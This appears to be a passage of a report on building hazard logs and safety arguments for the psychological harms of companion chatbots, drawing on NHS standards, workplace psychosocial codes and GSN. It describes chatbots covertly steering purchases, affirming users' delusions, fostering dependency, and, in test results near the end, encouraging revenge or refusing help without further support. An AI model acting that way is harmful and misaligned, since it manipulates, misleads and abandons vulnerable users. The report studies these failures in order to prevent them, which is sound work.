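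Winfield and colleagues tried the approach on two toys. RoboTed is a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. Its childminder mode lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear remotely. Purrble is a real toy that its makers present to children as an anxious little animal. Its heartbeat slows when a child strokes it, and soothing it is supposed to calm the child too. The toy contains a simple counter, which might add one point for a touch on the back and subtract 20 for being turned upside down.

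The two assessments contain 25 hazards, from tripping over the bear to unwashable fur. These are the rows closest to the chatbot's hazards:

| Toy | Hazard | What could happen | Level | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTed | Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | The bear "needs to sleep" |
| RoboTed | Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
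| RoboTed | Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal when childminder mode is on |
| RoboTed | Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on childminder mode | High | Remove the mode |
| Purrble | Dependency | The child becomes more anxious when the toy is unavailable | Medium | Limit time with it and show the battery level |
| Purrble | Over-reliance | Adults use it as a quick fix and ignore deeper problems | Low to medium | Consider other kinds of support |

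Childminder mode was the only function that Winfield and colleagues rejected outright. A log should include removing a feature as an option, because a team filling in a column headed "control" will tend to look for a warning or a setting even when removal is better. Removing the mode would also deal with the child's over-trust, since she could no longer confuse the two modes. Someone reading the rows separately could miss this and spend money on a signal for the removed mode.

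Some proposed controls can cause harms listed in other rows. A bear that announces it needs to sleep encourages the child to think it is alive, which is the deception hazard. Limiting a child's time with Purrble may mean taking it away when she is upset, which is the harm described in the dependency row. The tables have no column for side effects, so nobody has to consider these conflicts.

RoboTed's table includes the child's belief that the bear has feelings, but Purrble's has no row for deception, even though the toy depends on children attributing feelings to it. The benefit may justify the pretence, as it does with a puppet, but a log should still include the hazard and the reason for accepting it.

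Winfield and colleagues call the process subjective and note that there are no agreed measures of over-trust or dependency. They don't explain how they combined severity and likelihood into high, medium and low levels, so another team could reach different levels, and neither team could show that the other was wrong.

### How the NHS keeps a hazard log

The toy tables also lack owners, evidence, dates and a second rating for the risk after controls. NHS practice supplies most of these. In England, DCB0129 sets out how manufacturers of health software must manage clinical risk, and DCB0160 does the same for the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use it. Each assesses its own risks and needs a clinical safety officer.

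BSMHFT's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) shows how this works in a mental health trust in Birmingham and Solihull. Each row of its template log starts with the hazard, its possible causes and its effect on the patient. Staff list existing controls and rate severity and likelihood. They then add further controls, under design, testing, training or changes to working practice, and rate the hazard again. The row ends with the actions still to be done, their owner and a status:

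- **Open:** the supplier still has work to do.
- **Transferred:** the supplier has finished, but the trust has not.
- **Closed:** both have finished.

The safety officer reviews and approves every version of the log, then recommends whether to deploy the software, and an executive decides. The trust issues a fixed copy of the log with each clinical safety case report. The report is a readable summary of the argument, the remaining risks and any limits on how staff may use the system. The trust issues one before deployment, whenever the system changes, and after deployment if an assumption or control turns out to be wrong. It also analyses the hazards of taking a system out of service. A chatbot developer should do the same, because retiring a familiar version can cause grief.

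A team needs to agree on what the log's columns mean before filling them in. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a firm that trains safety officers, reports that people interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. The chatbot's team rates each hazard as if it had no controls, and should state this at the top of the log.

The severity scale in NHS England's *111 Referral Standard* includes psychological harm. Its lowest class includes "minor psychological upset" for one person. Severe psychological trauma is "considerable" if it affects one person and "major" if it affects several. This would help with H3, but the word "trauma" suits a shock better than a gradual loss of company, so the scale might not cover the widower under H2 at all.

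Counting the people affected also makes the rating depend on whether the team considers one user or all of them. *UK Core Hazard Log*, a published log of generic hazards in health software, has a five-by-five grid of likelihood and consequence, in which a rating of 5 is unacceptable. For a single user of the chatbot, severe trauma is very unlikely, so the likelihood is "very low" and the consequence "considerable", which gives a rating of 2. Across 10 million users, several such cases a year are nearly certain, so the likelihood is "very high" and the consequence "major", which gives a 5. The team should enter both ratings, because the gap between them shows how much of the danger comes from the number of users.

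### NHS revisions in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 versions of both standards are still current, but NHS England is reviewing them. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, all 11 focus groups, held between January and July 2025, identified important gaps, including in the governance of AI. In the consultation that followed, NHS England asked whether the guidance should extend to AI, whether to keep the word "clinical", and whether people who aren't registered health or care professionals should be able to become safety officers. The consultation's closing date is 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

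Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the present versions of the standards, but new powers, in force since July 2025 and February 2026, mean that future versions could require full compliance and could also bind IT suppliers. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England says it also plans to publish example hazard logs for AI scribes, which take notes during consultations. These may become the nearest official model for a product based on a language model, although people have little opportunity to use a scribe for companionship.

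None of this covers the example chatbot, which the public uses directly. Its log should not include the status "transferred", because its users have no trained staff to carry out a control. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that an NHS organisation can request the manufacturer's safety case report and then has to make sure that any controls transferred to it are in place. The hospital has trained staff who can do that. If the chatbot's developer "transfers" a control to the widower by telling him in the terms of use not to rely on the chatbot for company, no one will carry it out.

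### Psychosocial hazards at work

Occupational health specialists have the most experience with hazards that act through the mind and involve no machine fault. ISO 45003 (ISO, 2021) gives guidance on managing psychosocial risks at work, and ISO began a periodic review of it in April 2026. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Psychosocial risk* reproduces the standard's definition of psychosocial risk, which combines the likelihood of exposure to work-related psychosocial hazards with the severity of the injury or illness they can cause.

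In Australia, psychosocial hazards at work come under health and safety law. Safe Work Australia's *Managing psychosocial hazards at work* (2022) is a national model for state codes, and SafeWork SA's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work* (2026) has applied in South Australia since 19 February. Both codes include a risk register. The South Australian code covers job demands, low control over one's work, poor support, and remote or isolated work, among other hazards. An employer must remove these risks or, if that isn't reasonably practicable, reduce them as far as it reasonably can.

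Under SafeWork SA's guidance, an employer has to consider how long, how often and how severely workers are exposed to hazards, and how those hazards combine. A chatbot's log should therefore link H2 to H3, because an isolated user has fewer people to question a suspicion. SafeWork SA also notes that a rare event can cause lasting stress. For example, a worker who has experienced violence once may keep expecting it to happen again. Similarly, a user who lost a familiar version of the chatbot may dread every later update.

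The employer's position is much harder to copy. A manager with 40 staff knows who works alone at night and can change the rota, but the chatbot's developer doesn't know which of its 10 million users are lonely and can't alter their jobs or families. Isolation at work is also a condition the employer created and can change, while under H2 it may be why someone turned to the chatbot, the result of using it, or both.

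The duty on suppliers is also narrower. Designers, manufacturers and suppliers of equipment must protect psychological as well as physical health, but only for people at or near a workplace, which excludes the widower in his living room. Even if an employer gave the chatbot to its staff, lawyers might dispute whether software counts as equipment, because the code's description lists machinery, appliances and tools but not programs.

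### Why over-trust needs a different kind of entry

Engineers already log human factors, such as a confusing display or an operator's excessive trust in an alarm. Psychosocial hazards such as dependency should go in a separate column, because the person's state of mind is part of the harm and not just a cause of it, as it normally is in a human-factors entry.

One way to tell the two groups apart is to cross out the accident at the end of the row and see whether any harm remains. Parents who trust RoboTed too much might leave a child alone, and she might fall downstairs. Without the fall, the misplaced trust has hurt nobody. But the widower under H2 has lost touch with his sister whether or not an accident follows, and a man who has become more convinced that his neighbours are signalling to him is worse off even if he never confronts them. The child who confides in RoboTed without knowing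 that her parents are listening belongs in both groups, because trust leads her to share the secret and learning that they heard it would hurt in itself.

The distinction affects the choice of control. Over-trust usually calls for better information, such as a clear statement of how often the system is wrong. That would help with H3, where the chatbot sounds more certain than it should. It would do little for H2, because the widower may know he is talking to a program and still be unable to skip a night.

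Existing guidance on human factors also has gaps. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cites a report from the AI Airlock, a British test programme for AI medical devices. The report found that current standards don't fully address over-reliance, loss of skill or automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily). A team that moved H2 into its human-factors file would therefore find no ready-made method there.

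### A worked log for the chatbot

The three rows below appear as columns for readability. All entries are invented, and the ratings use the PsySIL classes for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

| Field | H1: covert steering | H2: reliance that displaces people | H3: affirming a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training rewards replies that keep users subscribed | A warm manner and a good memory make the chatbot the easiest company to find | Training rewards agreement, and memory stores suspicions as facts |
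| Affected group | People choosing what to buy, especially those who have confided a money worry | Isolated or bereaved people who want company most evenings | People prone to delusions who want a suspicion confirmed |
| Early signs | Users reverse purchases within days | Nightly sessions lengthen, and users become distressed during outages | The same suspicion returns in a third session, or the user plans to act on it |
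| Rating before controls | S1, E4, C3: level B; about 100,000 people a year, mostly small losses | S3, E3, C3: level C; about 20,000 people a year | S3, E2, C3: level B; about 100 severe episodes a year |
| Control | Remove sales from the training signal, and always show the cheapest option | Ask about friends and relatives, and offer to help arrange a visit | Record who said what, and offer ordinary explanations |
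| Side effect of the control | Longer replies, which some users stop reading | The user feels pushed away and hides his loneliness | The user feels disbelieved, or the chatbot plays down a real threat |
| Evidence | Transcript review finished; comparison of purchases due in March | Six-month study of social contact under way | Multi-session test failed, with 3 affirmations per 1,000 sessions |
| Owner | Head of model training | Product lead for memory | Engineer in charge of memory |
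| Review trigger | A new price, product or sales target | A change in memory or tone, or social contact below 97% of the comparison group's | A change in memory or training, or five severe episodes in a quarter |
| Status | Open | Open | Open |

The entry for the affected group describes what people want from the chatbot as well as who they are. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users and found that the link between a user's vulnerability and worrying replies depended on what the user was trying to do. "Bereaved people" would be too broad for H2, since a widow who uses the chatbot only for recipes faces little of this risk.

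Reported cases can suggest early signs. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues include a user who was deeply attached to Ani, a companion character in the chatbot Grok. When Ani went offline for three days, the user became distressed and irritable and slipped back into negative thinking. The team can therefore check what users write after an outage for signs of dependency. Another case shows why plans matter under H3. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment believed his relationship with a Meta chatbot was real, set out to meet "her", and died after a fall on the way.

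Looking for such signs means analysing private conversations, and "intrusive surveillance" is one of the hazards in the South Australian code. The chatbot's team could reduce the intrusion by having software count sessions and repeated topics, and by letting staff read a conversation only with the user's consent. The team would then miss some users, and the log should record this.

The side effects of controls need as much thought as the controls themselves. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier research in which abrupt refusals distressed users. For H3, the more awkward problem is that some threats are real. Someone whose former partner is following her may sound much like someone with a delusion, and a chatbot that keeps offering ordinary explanations could persuade her to ignore the danger. The control needs an exception for anyone who describes a specific threat, even though the exception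 will also cover some people with delusions.

A team can also check the rows against the limits. If the new memory prevents 60 of the 100 severe episodes expected under H3, 40 remain, which is twice the limit of 20. The rest of the reduction has to come from training. The engineer who owns H3 is in charge of memory but has no authority over training, so they can finish every memory task and still not be able to close the row. H3 needs an owner with authority over both.

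Putting the head of subscriptions in charge of H1 would create a conflict of interest. That person knows most about how the chatbot sells, but would lose revenue if the control worked. A clinician outside the product teams should approve changes to all three rows, much as an NHS safety officer does, and an executive should sign any decision to accept the remaining risk.

### A weak row and a useful one

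A log can have every field filled in and still give the team no useful information. Both versions of the example entry below are complete. They cover grief after an update, which the team might add as a separate hazard under H2.

| Field | Weak row | Useful row |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Users dislike updates | An update changes a manner or deletes a memory that an attached user relies on |
| Cause | Users are too attached | The new version loses stored names, and the change comes without notice |
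| Affected group | Vulnerable users | People who have used the chatbot on most evenings for three months |
| Early signs | Complaints | Users type in the same personal facts again, or write about losing someone |
| Rating | Medium | S3, E2, C3: level B, because distress may last and users can't refuse the update |
| Control | Tell users | Two weeks' notice, a tested transfer of memories, and the old version for 90 days |
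| Side effect of the control | None | Notice worries some users early, and the old version keeps its faults under H3 |
| Evidence | No serious complaints so far | A trial that compares updated and non-updated volunteers after 1, 4 and 12 weeks |
| Owner | Safety team | Release manager |
| Review trigger | Once a year | Every update, and the retirement of any version |

The weak row lists the users as the cause, so it gives an engineer nothing to change. A reviewer can't check "medium" without knowing the scale, and "vulnerable users" could mean almost anyone. The lack of complaints is poor evidence because a user who feels he has lost a friend may stop using the service without complaining. If the chatbot changes every month, a yearly review would come too late to prevent harm from earlier versions.

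The useful row takes more work, so the team can't write one for every irritation. It could keep a short list of minor hazards with one line each, and move a hazard to the full log when its rating reaches level A or a reported case of serious harm matches it. Version history matters for both. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for dates or version control so that reviewers can follow each hazard from its discovery onwards. For the chatbot, each entry should also name the model version the team tested, because a transcript review of the March release is weak evidence about a model that replaced it in June.

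## Writing the safety argument

The hazard log records a control and some evidence for each hazard, but not the reasons these should satisfy a sceptic. For H2 (reliance that displaces people), the log lists an offer to help arrange visits and a study of social contact. Someone still has to argue that these justify accepting the remaining risk. Engineers often set out such arguments as diagrams that show what supports each claim.

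### Goal Structuring Notation

Aftab recounts that early safety cases could run to volumes of often unmanageable text. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to deal with this. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces GSN to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of everyday argument stresses why evidence supports a claim. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to evidence cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

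A small argument about the example chatbot's memory uses most of the symbols:

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a claim | Rectangle | G1: The memory does not turn a user's suspicion into a fact |
| Context: the conditions under which the claim applies | Rounded rectangle | C1: The June release, in English |
| Strategy: how the goal breaks down into smaller ones | Parallelogram | S1: Argue over each step that could lose the words "the user thinks" |
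| Sub-goals | Rectangles | G2: Saved notes record who said what. G3: Retrieved notes still show who said it |
| Solution: a reference to evidence | Circle | Sn1: A check of 1,000 saved notes, for G2. Sn2: A check of 1,000 retrieved notes, for G3 |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A1: No other part of the chatbot stores what users say |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by". They run from G1 to the strategy, from the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those goals to its solution. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of" and lead to C1 and A1. A hollow diamond under a goal means the team hasn't yet developed the argument for that goal.

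The strategy is the easiest element to leave out, but it is often the most useful one to challenge. Suppose the software also condenses old notes once a month. That step might delete the words "the user thinks", so G1 could be false even if G2 and G3 are both true. A reviewer who reads S1 can ask whether the team has listed every step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between, so a reviewer can question only the test results.

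Engineers divide large arguments into modules, and an "away goal" refers to a claim that another module supports. A black square on a link marks an assurance claim point, where engineers attach a separate confidence argument that gives reasons to trust that step. For Sn1, that argument might cover how the team chose the 1,000 notes. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular product.

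New evidence can defeat even a sound GSN argument, and the argument supports only its top-level claim. If G1 is true, the chatbot may still tell a user within a single conversation that his neighbours' flashing light sounds deliberate.

### Patterns for harm that isn't physical

The published patterns that come closest to addressing psychological harm are from work on the ethics of AI. They differ on whether such harm belongs in the safety case or alongside it.

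*A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017) proposes a separate "ethics case" to accompany the safety case for a self-driving car. Its top claim is that the car's behaviour is ethically appropriate for where people will use it. The developer supports this with claims that its engineers followed a professional code, that it specified how the car should behave ethically in line with local law and norms, and that the car follows that specification closely enough. Where the car doesn't, the developer has to justify the gap.

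They mainly consider who bears the risk. A car that keeps closer to a small car than to a truck may protect its own passengers at the expense of the people in the small car. Developers therefore have to choose a "risk profile". Under "fairness in improvement", they try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. Under "fairness in outcome", they work on the greatest risk first, so that the risks end up similar. For the example chatbot, developers seeking fairness in outcome would start with H2 because it has the highest rating, while those seeking fairness in improvement would need to make some progress on all three hazards.

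A chatbot developer could use the ethics case to state that its chatbot never presents itself as a substitute for family, and then measure how often the chatbot breaks that rule. But Menon and Alexander wrote about road accidents and offer no way to measure psychological harm. Their approach also relies on existing norms, which drivers have had a century to settle. People haven't agreed on norms for chatbots, such as how affectionate one may be towards a widower.

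Porter and colleagues treat safety as part of ethics. Their top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They support this claim with arguments about justice, benefit, harm and human autonomy, and support those in turn with an argument about transparency. They illustrate this structure with an imaginary robo-taxi service, whose risks include anxiety among passengers and pedestrians.

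All three of the chatbot's hazards fit this pattern. The argument about harm covers addiction, anxiety and trauma, so it would include H2. For each group at risk, the developer has to claim that it has correctly identified the kind of hazard, its likelihood and its severity, and that it will keep monitoring. The autonomy argument includes claims that the system doesn't unduly nudge people, which covers H1 (covert steering), and that it doesn't deceive or misinform them, which covers much of H3 (affirming false beliefs).

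The justice argument is the most demanding. It requires that no group bear only risk, and that people who bear risk for little benefit receive more benefit or some compensation. Porter and colleagues suggest retraining for taxi drivers who lose work to robo-taxis. If the chatbot has strengthened a man's belief that his neighbours are signalling to him, it is hard to think of comparable compensation, so the developer would have to reduce that risk instead.

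They also require informed consent, including a chance to opt out. The widower can give informed consent in his first week. By the sixth month he may be unable to go a night without the system, and his continued use would then be a symptom of the harm and poor evidence that he consents.

The pattern shows a developer which claims to make but not how to establish them. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to specify, measure and manage psychological and other non-physical hazards, and whether thresholds for tolerable risk exist. They also leave open what makes a constraint on autonomy "undue". They propose that a mixed team and the people affected settle the trade-offs by moving back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts until everyone can endorse the result.

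*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places this ethics pattern above two technical layers. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The middle layer covers the whole system in its setting, including whether people rely on it too much or too little. The bottom layer covers the AI model, with separate arguments for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

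At the system level, a developer has to argue that the product is safe both within and outside its intended context. The chatbot's developer therefore can't dismiss H2 because it didn't design the chatbot to be a companion. In one case that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected, a person's conversations with ChatGPT shifted over months from academic and casual topics to emotional ones.

The layers let a reader trace a harm down to a decision about training. In one example, an AI system recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden changes of dose are dangerous, and the original system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers retrained it with a penalty for such changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. For H2, a developer could similarly penalise replies that discourage outside contact. But the clinicians'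 3% was a rough benchmark for good practice, and no profession has set a comparable standard for keeping a lonely person company.

Habli and colleagues don't work through any psychological hazard. Their closest example is a robot that helps people dress, for which psychological harm to the user is one item in a table of concerns. They acknowledge that developers have few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements, and they call for case studies of real systems.

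They mention an alternative to their ethics pattern, the bottom-up approach of Christopher Burr and David Leslie, in which the people affected help to design the argument instead of filling in a structure that experts have already chosen. For a product that affects mental health, this could change the claims. A former user might propose "I can stop without feeling that I have abandoned someone", which few engineers would think of. It remains unclear whose view should prevail when current users want a warmth that former users regret. A regulator would also find it hard to compare two products with entirely different arguments.

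### Aftab's clinical chatbots

Aftab's thesis on chatbots that talk to patients is the most complete worked example close to this subject. It works from a chatbot's possible failures to hazards and requirements, then presents and evaluates a GSN argument.

The classification of failures begins with a model from aviation safety that divides a system into software, hardware, environment and people. Aftab divides the software into the user interface and the stages a spoken request passes through: recognising the words, working out what the user wants, choosing an action and composing a reply. Each has its own failures. A chatbot might confuse Benazepril, a drug for high blood pressure, with the antihistamine Benadryl. It might also mistake a user's report that their husband is losing consciousness for a request for his contact details, and ask for his name.

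These failures stem from faults in the training data, such as too few examples of a rare emergency, and faults in the model, such as high confidence in a wrong answer. Aftab revised the classification after applying it to real systems. In the main case study, of a system used in NHS hospitals, some important failures came from the clinical supervisor who checked the chatbot's work. Aftab therefore gave the supervisor and the patient separate entries.

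Aftab then derives requirements for the system, the language model and the data. For example, the system has to confirm a critical symptom with the user before it continues, and the language model has to recognise at least 90% of critical requests. The data has to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The GSN argument starts with a claim about the whole chatbot, then moves to each hazard, and then to the model and its data. Confidence arguments justify particular steps, such as the choice of data on cataract symptoms.

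Aftab evaluated the method with an experiment and interviews. For the experiment, Aftab built a component that estimates how unsure it is about a user's meaning, so that the chatbot can ask for clarification or decline a question outside its scope. Clinical and technical stakeholders interviewed about the finished analysis largely agreed that the hazards were realistic. Aftab concludes that the method helps to identify failures that depend on context and to trace hazards to controls. The interviews are reasonable evidence that specialists find the argument credible, but not that patients were harmed less.

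A chatbot team could set requirements for H3 at the same three levels. The system would have to offer an ordinary explanation whenever a user describes a private suspicion. The model would have to stay within the team's existing limit on affirming such suspicions. The training data would have to include long conversations in which a user keeps returning to the same idea.

The classification of failures is harder to reuse, even though the NHS definition of harm that Aftab quotes includes psychological trauma. Like failure mode and effects analysis, the classification would miss most of H2, because a warm reply isn't a failure. Aftab lists a lack of empathy in sensitive conversations as a design failure, but warmth is one of the causes of H2. Estimating uncertainty wouldn't catch H3 either, because a chatbot can interpret the user's message correctly and still agree with what the user says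 about the neighbours.

Aftab studied chatbots made of separate components and says the thesis doesn't establish whether its methods apply to chatbots built on large language models. Aftab also doesn't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Four lines of argument

Whichever pattern a developer uses, the safety argument needs a reason why each risk is low. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four possible reasons for advanced AI in 2024, and Habli and colleagues redraw them in GSN. The system may be unable to cause the harm, controls may prevent it, the system may be trustworthy enough not to cause it, or credible AI advisers may oversee the system.

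AI advisers are a poor choice for psychological harm, because an adviser built on a similar model may share the chatbot's tendency to agree with people. Ordinary safety practice offers another option, which is to catch harm early enough to repair it. That leaves a chatbot developer with these lines of argument:

| Line of argument | H1: covert steering | H2: reliance that displaces people | H3: affirming a false belief |
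|---|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the ability | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| It does not tend to behave so | Useful | Some use | Main argument |
| Safeguards stop it | Main argument | Some use | Useful |
| Harm is caught and repaired in time | Useful for lost money | Main argument | Last resort |

The "lacks the ability" argument works best for harms that require a rare skill. If a model repeatedly fails to help experts with the difficult steps in making a weapon, that is fairly good evidence that it can't help a novice. A model needs no rare skill to cause dependency, only the warmth and memory that its developer advertises. Even Purrble, a toy that uses no language, can raise a concern about dependency. The user is also part of the cause, so a test of the model alone can't show that dependency won't develop.

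*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, 15,000 of the example chatbot's users would show such signs each week. Signs of attachment in messages aren't proof of harm, and some dependent users may never express their attachment. Even so, the developer of a similar product could hardly claim that the product can't make anyone dependent.

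For H2, the better argument is that the team can detect harm and reverse it. Social contact usually declines over months, and during that time the widower can still ring his sister. This argument only works if somebody notices the decline, so the developer also needs to measure what happens to isolated users. Tests of the chatbot's behaviour help less, because harm can occur even when no single reply is at fault.

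Safeguards suit H1 because the developer controls most of what covert steering requires. The developer can apply the controls in the hazard log and also stop the chatbot from using worries that users have confided when it advises them on purchases. It can refund a subscription that someone bought under pressure, but it can't easily undo the effects of advice that led someone to leave a job.

H3 depends most on showing that the chatbot doesn't tend to affirm unfounded beliefs, because a single conversation may cause the harm. Short tests with ordinary questions are not enough to show this. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should reflect how vulnerable people use chatbots, including long conversations and emotional dynamics that general collections of chats don't capture. A memory that records who said what is a further safeguard. Detecting the harm later is a last resort, because by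 then the user may be in hospital or have confronted the neighbours.

### A dispute over frontier safety cases

Developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models have mainly applied such arguments to catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* contends that their safety cases have drifted from the engineering practice that inspired them. It adds that developers who borrow the name without the techniques can't cite the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them for AI.

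The critique's main complaint is that frontier safety cases tend to come too late, justifying the release of a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. Aviation engineers run tests too, but their argument also relies on decisions they made throughout the design. The critique therefore divides its own example argument into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

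The critique also objects to the choice of harms. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe in terms of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which excludes psychological harm from a sycophantic model. It questions whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions, and who would decide that.

The critique's discussion of residual risk includes a difficult case for H3. Training a model on human feedback to refuse requests about weapons can also make it more sycophantic, and the critique notes that the person responsible may choose to accept that risk. The chatbot's team should record any such side effect under H3, because the users who bear it may gain little from the weapons safeguard.

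There are reasonable replies to this critique, which itself acknowledges that the evaluations are rigorous and that some frontier work already discusses earlier stages and monitoring after release. The focus on catastrophe is also partly a deliberate choice of scope, and a developer could write a separate case for other harms. Google has since added harmful manipulation to its framework, but not dependency.

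The comparison with aviation also has limits. An engineer can predict much of how a turbine blade will behave from its shape and material, but nobody can reliably predict from training decisions how a chatbot will affect a lonely man over six months. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on studies of the finished product. Traditional practice is also less proven than the critique implies. Habli and colleagues note that critics see little robust evidence for safety cases as a method of regulation, and say that industries adopt them mostly because they seem sensible.

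The critique's example deals with deceptive AI and weapons, so it doesn't show how to write the psychological argument that the critique finds missing. The critique also isn't independent of the other work described here. Ibrahim Habli helped write it, the BIG argument, and Porter and colleagues' pattern, and he supervised Aftab's thesis. Agreement among these four works should count as one research group's view.

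Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a more basic objection in 2025. He argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, which he believes make people reason worse. The critique replies that developers working on a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers have long criticised "paper safety", in which a case is written only to approve a decision already made. This is a fair description of good practice, but a team whose job is to argue that H2 is under control will still tend to find reasons to think so. Including the best objections in the argument itself is a partial remedy.

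### A worked argument for H2

The argument below includes claims about both development and testing, along with two defeaters (specific reasons to doubt the argument). All the results are invented.

- **G1 (top goal):** During their first six months of use, reliance on the chatbot does not reduce isolated adults' contact with other people beyond the agreed limits.
  - **C1 (context):** The June release, with memory switched on.
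  - **C2 (context):** "Isolated" means in touch with friends or relatives on fewer than three days a week when use begins.
  - **C3 (context):** Average contact must stay at 95% or more of the level among similar people who don't use the chatbot. The share of people whose contact halves may be at most two percentage points higher than in that comparison group.
  - **S1 (strategy):** Argue from the chatbot's design to its behaviour, its effect on users, and the repair of any harm.
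    - **G2:** The developer did not design or train the chatbot to increase reliance.
      - **Sn1:** Training records, which show no reward for time spent or return visits.
      - **Sn2:** A clinician's design review, which led the team to remove messages such as "I missed you".
    - **G3:** The chatbot seldom discourages outside contact or presents itself as a substitute for it.
      - **Sn3:** 3,000 simulated relationships of 30 sessions each, with failures in 12.
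      - **Sn4:** Two trained reviewers' assessment of 500 real conversations, shared with the users' consent.
    - **G4:** Isolated adults keep up their contact with others and can cut down their use.
      - **Sn5:** A six-month study of 2,000 isolated users and 2,000 similar non-users. Users' average contact was 98% of the non-users', with a margin of error of two percentage points.
      - **Sn6:** A trial in which 300 users tried to halve their use for two weeks, and 282 managed it without marked distress.
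    - **G5:** The developer notices when a user's contact falls sharply, and helps in time.
      - **Sn7:** Monthly questions to the users in the study, which identified 70 of the 100 whose contact had halved.
      - **Sn8:** A follow-up of those 70 after the chatbot offered to help arrange visits. Within three months, 45 had regained most of their contact.
  - **D1 (defeater for G4):** An average can hide serious harm to a minority. If one user in ten lost half their contact and nobody else lost any, the average would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which meets the first limit.
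    - **Reply:** A reviewer raised this before anyone saw the results, so the team added the second limit in C3. Contact halved for 5% of users and 4.5% of non-users. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3, so it is below the limit of two.
  - **D2 (defeater for the wider case):** Dependency may take more than six months to do harm, and the scope statement covers 12.
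    - **Reply:** The team agrees, and G1 therefore covers only six months. The volunteers will stay in the study for another six. They started before the release, so a later fall in contact should appear among them before it appears among new users. H2 stays open in the hazard log.

G4 matters most because the top claim would fail if isolated users were losing contact with other people, even if the design process was careful and the transcripts were clean. G5 is the weakest branch because the monthly questions missed 30 people and some of the 45 might have recovered without help. The team could test whether people recover without help by following the 90 non-users whose contact also halved.

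The arithmetic in the reply to D1 is sound, but whether the limit is acceptable remains a value judgement. If 5% of the chatbot's 10 million users are isolated adults, the second limit would allow the chatbot to halve the social contact of up to 10,000 people. Anyone who thinks that is too many should object to C3, since better evidence for G4 wouldn't answer the objection.

Published research can't yet settle D2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on general-purpose AI and mental health as limited, with small samples and a lack of long-term studies. It also reports that signs of emotional dependence are more common among heavy users, but this correlation doesn't show whether heavy use causes dependence or results from it.

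The argument doesn't yet cover two groups. People who used earlier versions for years won't benefit from the volunteers' head start, and G1 leaves out teenagers, although the scope statement covers everyone aged 13 or over. Each group needs its own goal, with a hollow diamond beneath it until the team has evidence. Until then, the developer can't claim that the risk from H2 is acceptable for everyone in scope.

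## Evidence from tests on the model

In the worked argument for H2, goal G3 is the claim that the chatbot seldom discourages outside contact. A team can test this before release by having software play the user and a second model grade the replies. These tests are practical to repeat for every version, and they can cover situations that would be unethical to create for real people, such as a delusion that grows for weeks. They can't support G4, the claim that isolated adults keep up their contact with others, because simulated users have no real relationships to measure.

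A bad result is also more informative than a good one. If the chatbot tells a simulated user that the neighbours are signalling to him, the team knows the chatbot can do this, but if it never does, they know only that these particular conversations didn't produce such a reply.

### Simulated users

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned their 18 reported cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and circumstances. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the users' messages, following clinical models of how a condition develops from early signs to a crisis. In one scenario, a young girl chats about her puppy, then calls the chatbot her secret best friend, arrives late for ballet because of the chatbot, and panics when it is unavailable.

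Four models replied to these messages, which produced 157,054 pairs of message and reply. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither. Leaving out the opening small talk, 53% of replies improved the situation, 37% worsened it and 10% were neutral. The models differed widely:

| Model | Replies that helped, on average | Typical failure |
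|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | Playing down distress in addiction |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 57.2% | Encouraging revenge, and romanticising attachment to an AI |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 43.8% | Refusing to help, with no further support |
| Euryale, a community-made model for role play | 25.8% | Treating aggression as normal |

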